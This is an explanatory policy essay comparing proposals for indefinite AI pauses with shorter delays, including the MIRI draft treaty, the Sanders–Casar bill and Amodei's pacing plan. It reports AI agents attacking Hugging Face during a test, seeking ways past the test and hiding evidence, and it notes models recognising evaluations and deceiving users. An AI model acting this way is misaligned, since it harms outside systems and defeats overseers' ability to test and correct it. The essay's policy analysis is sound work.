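# An indefinite AI pause or a delay of a few years: how the proposals differ and what each would achieve

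## Frontier AI and the parts of a request to slow it

Proposals to slow artificial intelligence (AI) concern the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Some people ask for an indefinite halt, with no fixed end date. Others ask for a bounded delay, after which development continues and the most dangerous capabilities arrive perhaps a few years later than they otherwise would. Both groups use the words "pause" and "slowdown", often loosely, so a listener learns little from either word alone about what would stop or for how long.

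A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. In March 2023 that meant OpenAI's GPT-4; in autumn 2026 frontier models included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Developers train such a model by passing huge quantities of data through a network of adjustable numbers and repeatedly correcting those numbers until the output improves. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes, a figure with more than twenty zeros. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program.

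A ban on training new AI models would not restrict inference, which is the use of models that already exist. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that publishes career advice and a podcast on AI risk, begins its explainer on slowing AI with this point, saying that if governments blocked every more powerful model tomorrow, people could still use ChatGPT or Claude exactly as they do today.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers intend. Developers try to instill those aims through training rather than programming them in directly. Much of that training rewards outputs that score well on some measure, and a model can learn to raise its score in ways nobody wanted.

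Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, which in turn build the next ones. It can begin well before AI does all the work. According to a company figure cited by 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long series of actions on a computer by themselves) do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. A day of agent work may be worth much less than a researcher's day, so the ratio is a poor measure of how much research has sped up. But the agents' work is mostly inference, so a restriction on training alone would allow much of it to continue.

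### Why slowing down became a mainstream question in 2026

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. By September he wanted the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress had become drastically faster since roughly the summer, chiefly because AI was increasingly able to build its own next generation. Outsiders can only partly check his account of these trends, though it is also an awkward one for the head of a company in a commercial race to publish.

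His other reason was an incident in July. The research institute METR found that roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face over six days during a test of their hacking skills. It also found that about 1,200 agents traded more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board as they looked for a way past the test (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). Investigators also found that agents had tried to hide or erase evidence of their actions (Hindustan Times, *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei argued that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have done catastrophic harm.

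The Indian Express reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all backed Amodei's call, though Hassabis said the details still needed work. According to 80,000 Hours, two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. Such general agreement doesn't commit anyone to much. Amodei had asked for pacing, which slows the growth of frontier capabilities without stopping it, while many people who worry about speed want something far stricter.

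### The four parts

Any request to slow AI has to specify which activities must stop, who must stop them, what would end the restriction, and what is exempt. Proposals that sound alike often differ on at least one of these points, and a proposal that omits one is hard to assess.

A rule to slow frontier AI can stop an activity, such as training or release, limit an input, usually computing power, or take effect once a model shows a particular dangerous capability. Compute limits appeal to rule-makers because they can set them before a model exists, and because frontier training needs very large numbers of specialized chips in big data centers. But compute is an imperfect measure of capability. 80,000 Hours compares a compute limit to a limit on a car's fuel, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine. It points to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in early 2025 released a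 model that rivaled the best American ones, reportedly using a fraction of the computing power. A rule tied to capability targets the danger directly, but by the time a test detects the capability, the model already exists and someone could steal it.

A pause can apply to one company, every company in a country, or everyone. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI acted alone in the summer of 2026, when it suspended training of its most capable model for a little more than two weeks. A company that pauses alone for a month gives its rivals about a month to gain on it. 80,000 Hours argues that a rival could gain the equivalent of several months if its AI could do all the work of AI research, including choosing what to try next, because the AI would do more work in the same time and improve while doing it. No company has shown that degree of automation, but the argument explains why so many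 proposals require rules that bind all the leading developers at once.

A restriction can end on a date, on a condition, or when some named body decides. A date is predictable, but the restriction then ends whether or not anyone has solved the problem. Ending it on a condition, such as a solution being found, requires a test that people trust. Such tests are not yet reliable. Safety testers found that Astra could recognize that it was being tested around half the time, according to 80,000 Hours, which makes good behavior under testing weak evidence of good behavior elsewhere.

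Exemptions usually cover models already on the market and research meant to make them safer. They determine much of what the public loses under a restriction and how much progress toward the next frontier model can continue while it is in force.

### The six-month letter of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks from AI and other technologies, published the best-known request of this kind in March 2023, about a week after the release of GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked for a stop to the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" but did not define "powerful". Nine days later, the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) proposed training compute as a good proxy and suggested that a pause could cover runs above some threshold, without naming a number. Altman rightly complained that the letter lacked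 technical detail about where the pause was needed.

The signatories asked all AI labs for a pause that would be public and verifiable and include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange one quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The institute explained that the request applied in practice to very few developers, and that six months would be too short for other countries to catch up.

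The letter is less clear about what would end the pause than its reputation as a "six-month letter" suggests. The signatories asked for "at least 6 months", which is a minimum with no maximum. During that time, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, overseen by outside auditors, that would make complying systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The signatories also endorsed the general principle that developers should build powerful systems only once people are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. The letter does not specify what happens if the protocols are unfinished after six months. The institute expected the wider governance work, including new regulators and liability rules, to take longer than that. A reader could fairly take the letter as a request for a short delay or as the start of an open-ended one.

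The proposed pause exempted all AI research below the level of GPT-4 and the use of systems already on the market. The signatories wanted researchers to turn to making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and robust.

The letter now has 31,810 signatures on the institute's page. MIT Technology Review's *What’s changed since the “pause AI” letter six months ago?* (2023) names Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio among the early signatories. The Indian Express reports that Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who work on AI ethics, criticized the letter for dwelling on hypothetical future threats and ignoring the misuse of AI already under way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the danger of extinction from AI, thought the letter asked for far too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training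 runs.

Amodei did not sign either. In 2026 he wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models, he argued, were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a reasonable objection to a pause for alignment research, but it has less force against the letter's program, much of which concerned audits, regulators, liability and tracking large computing facilities. Governments could have worked on all of these while models were still weak.

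No general pause followed. Albergotti (2023) observed in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* that by September 2023 companies and consumers had only accelerated their adoption of AI. In the Future of Life Institute's *Six Month Pause Expiry Press Release with Signatories* (2023), the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, complained that the companies acknowledged massive risks and a possible need for a pause but were "unable or unwilling to say when or even how" a slowdown might occur. Six months later, the Future of Life Institute (2024) conceded that the pause had not materialized but pointed to a year of political momentum and reported, among other news, the European Parliament's adoption of the AI Act. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, credited the letter with starting a global debate on whether to halt giant experiments. It may well have done so, but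 GPT-4 and the letter came out within days of each other, and it is hard to say how much of the alarm that followed was due to the letter.

### Time in force and achieved delay

If the labs had complied, the pause would have lasted at least six months. The next generation of models might have been delayed by a different amount, and that delay is usually more important for judging a proposal. If a capability would arrive on date T₀ without a restriction and arrives on date T₁ with it, the achieved delay is T₁ − T₀. Nobody observes T₀, so any figure for the achieved delay depends on a forecast of what developers would have done without the restriction.

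A ban on training can delay a capability by less time than the ban lasts. During a six-month ban on large training runs, companies could keep buying chips and testing methods on smaller models, both of which the 2023 letter would have permitted. This stock of unused chips and methods, known in the field as an overhang, would put developers in a better position when the ban ended than when it began, and the capability might arrive three months late instead of six. The delay also depends on when the ban starts. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. If that was accurate, then for part of the six months the leading developer would have had no GPT-5 run to stop, although it could still have been planning other models more powerful than GPT-4.

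A limit on compute also weakens as the compute needed for a given level of performance falls. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that in computer vision this requirement halved about every nine months, with wide uncertainty. If language models improved at that rate, three years would bring four halvings, and a model trained with the most compute allowed under an unchanged limit would match one that had needed sixteen times as much when the limit took effect.

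A measure that slows frontier AI can also delay development beyond the date the measure ends. Investors may move their money elsewhere during a long stop, or research teams may break up and need a year to rebuild.

Supporters of an indefinite pause and supporters of a short delay already disagree about voluntary steps. In November 2026 Anthropic adopted a waiting period of 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research on improving later ones. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waiting periods add up to 84 days, but the actual delay would probably be shorter because Anthropic could continue the research with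 its older models.

### What "indefinite" means

Matthew Barnett, who argued in 2023 that a long pause would probably do more harm than good, defined an indefinite pause by two criteria. Legal restrictions must delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with when it would have spread without them, and they must have no fixed, predictable expiration date. By advanced AI he meant systems that can automate nearly all human intellectual labor at an inference cost below $25 per subjective hour. He put the chance that society would impose such restrictions at between 10% and 50%.

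The ten years in this definition refer to actual delay, so a ban with no end date would fail the first criterion if developers learned to evade it after three years, even if it remained law for much longer. A fifteen-year ban with a fixed end date could meet the first criterion but would fail the second. The 2023 letter set no maximum length, but a pause of six months, or even two or three years, would have fallen well short of ten. Barnett also counted regulation strict enough to work as a ban, even if no legislator votes for a pause.

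The first criterion depends on later events, so nobody can apply it with confidence on the day a halt begins. The second is easier to check, and people ordinarily call a halt indefinite if it has no end date.

An indefinite pause can end, but nobody can say in advance when it will. Barnett specifies in his second criterion that the restrictions need not last forever. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2025, calls for a prohibition that lasts until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Such a ban could end after four years or forty, depending on how hard the conditions are to meet and who decides whether developers have met them.

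## Halts with no end date

Advocates of an indefinite halt do not set an end date because they think nobody can know in advance when superintelligence will be safe to build. Within days of the 2023 letter, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a worldwide moratorium that would also apply to governments and armies. It included a limit on compute that would fall over the years as algorithms improved. He thought learning to make superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years.

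In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the case at book length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and called for an international treaty. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding of AI would lead to human extinction. A halt could therefore end once people understand AI far better, but their argument doesn't imply a date for that.

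Four other researchers at the institute wrote the text of a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, since governments impose strict rules on nuclear plants for risks hundreds of times less likely. Readers can accept this argument without sharing the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at top AI conferences, in which 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The survey shows that the worry is common among researchers, but it is weak evidence of how large the risk is. Engineers can estimate reactor failures partly from experience with reactors, whereas the survey respondents were making personal judgments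 about something that has never happened.

Scher and colleagues argue that a treaty should permit a long halt, even if governments later decide that a shorter one is enough, because alignment is probably a hard technical problem and it will be hard to be confident in any solution. They concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race. They decline to plan on five years because that might be too short, and because governments would also need time to deal with unemployment, misuse and concentration of power.

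The argument is a good reason not to let a ban lapse automatically, but it doesn't rule out dates altogether. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which the MIRI researchers use as a model, took effect in 1970, and its parties didn't extend it indefinitely until 1995. Governments could likewise agree to a ten-year halt and then decide whether to renew it, but each renewal would give every party a chance to leave.

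A stronger reply from supporters of a short pause is that AI itself could do the alignment research and compress decades of work into a year or two. Scher and colleagues think this might work if developers were far more cautious than they are now, but they call it an irresponsible gamble. The first systems to match humans across all cognitive tasks may be unable to solve the problem quickly, and building more capable ones to help would add to the danger. Developers would also need to align those early systems or get useful work from them while they were misaligned, and it would be hard to know whether they had done either. Much of the disagreement over how long to stop is about how far to trust research done by such systems.

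### Two requests without a detailed text

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. It sets no compute limit and names nobody to decide whether those conditions are met. Because the statement is so short, people who disagree about whether companies should stop training today's models can easily sign it, but it also leaves open how close to superintelligence a company could lawfully get.

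PauseAI, a campaign group that organizes protests, would stop development earlier. It asks for a treaty that pauses the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers know how to build them safely and people can keep them under democratic control. The first condition resembles the scientific condition in the Statement on Superintelligence. The second is about who controls the systems, so a technical breakthrough alone would not satisfy it.

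### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. A treaty that banned only such a system would take effect too late, because nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do. They therefore propose that governments forbid the steps that lead toward superintelligence. They would prefer to set limits by capability but settle for training compute because inspectors can measure it.

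The draft would ban training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would submit its code and data beforehand and could use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and approve the run in writing, so either country could refuse. Runs below 10²² FLOP would not need permission. The international body that runs the agreement could make exceptions for work it considers safe, such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, and some exceptions could allow runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

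The upper limit was already below the frontier when the researchers proposed it. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10²⁴. People could keep using those models but could not train any of them further with more than 10²³ FLOP, a separate limit intended to prevent large upgrades to existing models. Scher and colleagues point out that arms treaties have set limits below existing stocks before, as when the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

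#### Finding and watching the chips

Inspectors can enforce a compute limit only if they know where the chips are. Under the draft, any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. The 16-chip cutoff is based on the compute thresholds. On fairly optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ useful operations per second. They would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but need about two years to reach 10²⁴.

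A cheat with a hidden cluster of that size could therefore exceed the lower threshold easily but would need a very long time to exceed the upper one. Ten such clusters working together could do it in about ten weeks, so the draft also forbids linking small clusters. Limits on small clusters would be the hardest to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to find data centers with 100,000 chips easily and those with 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about 1,000 and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

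Governments would have 120 days to locate and register these clusters and bring them into declared facilities. Large data centers could stay in place and in private hands. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger center and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory, which is feasible because few companies make the essential parts. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, fabricates about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print them. The United States and China, which would jointly govern the agreement, could also cap annual chip production so that no country could stockpile chips, withdraw and race ahead.

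Inside the facilities, inspectors would check that the chips run existing models and don't train prohibited ones. They could use cameras, measure electricity use or rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether it matches. They could also require slow connections between chips, since training needs much faster connections than inference does. If none of this gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Secure controls built into the chips could eventually replace much of the inspection, but the researchers expect these to take two to five years to develop. A "hardwired pause", a halt enforced by the chips, would need these controls from the start.

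The case for leaving inference largely unrestricted looks weaker now than when the draft was written. Scher and colleagues argued that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. They warned that if developers trained a model that could substantially automate AI research, governments would need to control inference as well as training, by more invasive means. OpenAI's later figure of three agent workdays for every human one casts doubt on the 2025 assumption, though it doesn't prove that agents can take over the research. A government that adopted the draft today would probably have to add rules on what existing models may be used for, and Scher and colleagues warn that such use may be difficult or even impossible to police.

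#### Restricting research

The draft would also have governments ban research on more capable general AI and research that could defeat the inspections. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but they propose it because better algorithms would steadily undo the compute limit. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model trained at the 10²⁴ limit four years after the limit took effect would match one that had needed 81 (3⁴) times as much compute at the start. Inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers.

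Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute requirement by a factor of about 7.2, which is equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A similar invention during the halt, or a completely different approach to AI that needed far fewer chips, could make the thresholds obsolete with little warning.

Enforcement would rely on the small number of people who can do this work, which the researchers estimate at thousands or tens of thousands. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors who found an unfamiliar method in a medium-sized training run would treat it as a sign of forbidden research. This is probably the hardest part of the draft to verify, because ideas are harder to count than chips. If some research continued despite the ban, the body running the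 agreement would have to keep lowering the compute thresholds, which would increasingly burden ordinary users of AI.

#### Stages, length and admitted costs

Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet have the political will for their proposal, so they suggest introducing it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures between countries and ending with the full agreement. Arms control has usually developed this way, and it gives governments something to do now. But AI development would continue during the early stages, and the researchers warn that the longer it continues, the more chips there will be to track and the harder it will be to monitor inference.

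They expect the halt to last as long as it takes to deal with the dangers, "potentially decades". It would have to be worldwide, since a partial halt would gain little time. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States halted, and that a halt by the United States and China without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years.

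They suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions. The alignment field should have a several-year record of solving the problems it takes on. Experts should agree that the methods for aligning superintelligence work. Controls on misuse and proliferation should be strong, and further development should take place in a single project under global monitoring. They leave the details open to negotiation.

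Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty has considerable drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections could leak sensitive information, and the AI industry and financial markets would lose money. Governments would also gain powers they could abuse, because the treaty would require them to concentrate AI chips in known places and keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that without the treaty, one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, a far greater concentration of power. This answer is persuasive only to readers who expect someone to build a controllable superintelligence fairly soon, because otherwise there is little to offset the risk that governments abuse their new powers.

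The treaty might also fail before the conditions were met. If a country ran a secret project, other governments might have to choose between trusting the treaty to stop it and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence first.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, announced a bill that combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. According to Axios's *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. He introduced the bill in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day.

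Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence between announcing the bill and introducing it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary from early September, included any system that could match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. In their later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a system must exceed human performance across most domains. Under both versions, a system also counts as superintelligence if it could disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the federal government. This second test resembles the MIRI draft's definition and has the same weakness, since nobody can safely run it on a finished system.

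The temporary pause in the House bill would leave more models unrestricted. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that the bill generally defines an advanced AI system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a figure that the secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. That threshold is ten times the MIRI ceiling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. An American company could legally train an equally capable model during the pause, and probably a better one, because methods have improved since.

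During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune the covered systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. Systems already released would stay available. "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," Casar told reporters, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. But as The Standard describes the rule, a company might be unable to retrain a released model to fix a dangerous fault, unless the full text allows an exception.

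#### The forbidden capabilities

The bill would ban superintelligence and also AI systems with capabilities that the sponsors regard as steps toward it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three of these "precursor characteristics": the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Scripps News adds attempts to escape human oversight and what Casar called "AI building AI", or recursive self-improvement. Casar said on a press call that targeting recursive self-improvement was critical, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

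The part about deception could have a wider effect than Casar's remark about ChatGPT suggests. Scher and colleagues cite several studies in which current models lied to their users despite their developers' best efforts to prevent it. If the capacity to deceive is enough to make a system illegal, products already on sale might be illegal too. The sponsors evidently don't intend this. According to their press release, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a company would have a chance to fix a model before losing it. The effect would depend heavily on how the department measured deception, and no accepted standard exists.

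#### Penalties and the rules after the pause

The maximum prison sentence would be 20 years, and Sanders said he modeled the penalties on the laws against unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The Standard reports that this sentence would apply to people who recklessly breach certain provisions, while others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. The government could also make a company hand over its technology for destruction.

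After the pause, developers of advanced AI would need a federal charter and would have to give regulators unrestricted access to their systems, staff and facilities. They would also have to submit a plan before developing a model and get approval before releasing it to the public. The department would work with the State Department toward international agreements to ban superintelligence. The sponsors would impose the pause at home without waiting for those agreements, and Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to this.

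#### Support and prospects

Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. One of them, the DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, said the most likely outcome of current development was "an existential catastrophe for humanity" (Associated Press, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Los Angeles Times). He was speaking for himself, not the company. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants an enforceable deal between the United States and China, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, called for "a more measured approach".

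Neither bill had become law by early November 2026. The Senate version was in the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House version was in the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. The Associated Press judged them unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump told the United Nations in September that he would not stifle the growth of AI, and his administration has ruled out mandatory licensing of new models. The sponsors want Democrats to make the bill a top priority if they win back Congress, and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of its original backers, has asked them to take it up on the first day.

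### Permanent bans, conditional halts and the test for ending them

Sanders had already introduced a bill in March 2026 (U.S. Senate, 2026) for another halt with no end date. It would impose a moratorium on building new data centers until Congress enacts legislation that protects the public from the dangers of AI. The comparison below includes that bill and treats the two parts of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act separately.

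| Request | What stops | What would end it | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's moratorium (2023) | Large training runs everywhere | No specific test | Nobody named |
| PauseAI's treaty | Training of the most powerful general models | Knowledge of how to build them safely, and democratic control | The governments in the treaty |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Nobody named |
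| MIRI draft agreement | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and research toward more capable general AI | Suggested conditions, including a proven field of alignment research | The United States and China, each with a veto |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Superintelligence and its precursors | Nothing | Congress, by repealing it |
| Sanders–Casar pause | Training or changing models above 10²⁵ operations | A staffed department with safety rules in place | Federal officials |
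| Data-center moratorium | Construction of new data centers | An AI safety law | Congress |

Only the Sanders–Casar ban is permanent by its own terms. Most advocates of indefinite halts want to delay superintelligence rather than renounce it forever, though critics often warn of lost benefits and permanent stagnation. Yudkowsky's moratorium is harder to classify because he tied it to a problem that he expected to take decades and did not describe what a solution would look like.

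Some conditions for ending a halt are much easier to verify than others. Anyone can see whether a law has passed, although people could still argue about whether a weak law protects the public. The condition for ending the Sanders–Casar pause is also fairly easy to check, but it is a poor measure of safety. A president who disliked the pause could fill the department quickly and approve lenient rules, while one who liked it could leave posts empty. The Senate could also keep a post empty by refusing to confirm the secretary. The pause could therefore last a few months or many years without anyone learning more about how to make AI safe.

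The scientific conditions measure the right thing but are much harder to apply. Pollsters could survey AI researchers every year, and governments could agree that, for example, nine in ten must consider a particular method safe. Governments would first have to decide who counts as an expert and what to do if a well-informed minority still predicted disaster. Public buy-in is easier to measure through polls or a referendum, though the result would depend on the wording of the question and how much people knew about the risks.

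Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. Nobody would build such systems during a halt, so researchers could show only that their methods work on weaker models. Many years of success would justify more confidence, but would not show that the methods work on the more capable systems. A cautious expert could always ask for more evidence, so a conditional halt might in practice become very long.

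The MIRI researchers deal with this partly by including a globally monitored project among their conditions, which would let development resume under supervision before all doubt was gone. Their draft also lets an international body change the compute thresholds, so governments could raise them in steps and study each new generation of models before allowing the next. The United States and China would both have to agree to every increase, and either could refuse for reasons unrelated to safety.

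## Delays with a planned resumption

Advocates of a bounded delay expect companies to keep building stronger AI, in most cases up to superintelligence, but want it to arrive later than it would under competition alone. Most think developers can do much of the safety work along the way, partly by using the models they are building, if progress is slow enough for that work to keep up.

Dario Amodei asks for one of the shorter delays. In his essay of 12 September 2026, he argued that gaining "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent the time on alignment. Researchers disagree about whether that is long enough. Amodei thought continuing at full speed would soon become dangerous. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable version of the Hugging Face swarm could take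 over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Several proposed delays last two or three years, or close to it. Amodei's figure reaches two years. The opening stop in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from July 2026, lasts a couple of years by one account, though the whole plan takes about a decade. The five-year pause that Scher and colleagues declined to plan on is somewhat longer.

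### Amodei's three steps

Under pacing as Amodei describes it, companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

He therefore starts with the evaluators. Each frontier company would give a team from an organization such as METR ongoing access much like an employee's. The team would examine the training process as well as the finished model, report incidents and check that the company keeps its safety commitments. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks similarly. Without embedded evaluators, outsiders have little way of telling whether a company that promised to hold back is doing so, though the evaluators don't slow anything down by themselves. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and had begun working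 with evaluators by the end of November.

The next step is an agreement among frontier companies in democratic countries on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Every week that a company slows down alone, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers, as Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. She reports that in 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. An agreement would remove much of this pressure, but competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to hold back their products. Amodei wants an antitrust waiver to allow such an agreement, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* He also wants companies to start setting voluntary standards while legislators work,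 because laws take time, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

The last step is coordination with authoritarian governments, especially China's. The New Indian Express describes four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause. Amodei's model for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement is SALT, the Cold War talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles. However, nobody can yet measure from outside how fast another country's AI is improving itself. Meanwhile, he would keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, protect American models better against theft, and act against unauthorized distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's. He hopes these restrictions will let the United States slow its most advanced AI development without losing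 its lead.

### His objections to a pause

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely.

The argument about authoritarian states is strong against a pause by democracies alone, but weak against one that China joined and inspectors could check. Amodei himself puts a full pause at the top of his list of possible agreements with China. The benefits of AI are a reason against any delay, including the one he proposes, and a stronger reason against a longer one.

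Amodei disagrees with the MIRI researchers mainly about whether people can build AI safely by anything like current methods. He thinks the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do, and that the right choices can make it "very small". He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, calls Amodei's view the operational excellence theory of alignment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but objects that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that the same will be true of far stronger ones.

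### Five principles for a law

Amodei's second essay also outlines legislation that would apply to companies at or near the frontier. His five principles are mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and safety standards that rise with a model's capabilities.

Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and again before releasing it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents. Covering internal use is important because a company can do a great deal with a model before selling it. A law that applied only at release would miss cases like the attack on Hugging Face by agents that were taking part in a test, not serving customers.

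Government agencies, or outside organizations that they license, would test and audit the models. Officials could then block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, supports the power to block but doubts that a good process can do that much. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he expects contested judgment calls whatever the procedure, because the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still prefers such judgment calls to letting companies weigh the risks and benefits of their own products.

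#### The waiting period

The speed limit is the most novel of the five. Amodei points out that AI already helps to build AI in mundane ways, such as writing code that filters training data. He calls recursive self-improvement "full" when it happens without any human involvement or understanding, and thinks it would be dangerous for any company to attempt. To separate the two, he would forbid companies to use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models until a waiting period had passed. This period would initially be perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.

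Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, quotes Amodei comparing the waiting period to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor to keep the chain reaction from running away. Researchers would use the time to study the new model before it helped to build the next. Lifland finds the idea promising but would make the period longer, since he expects 60 to 90 days to postpone the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Even that estimate is generous, because it depends on the rule covering every incremental improvement. A company might avoid much of the wait by dividing a large advance into many small ones, none "significantly" more capable than the last.

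#### Stops without an end date

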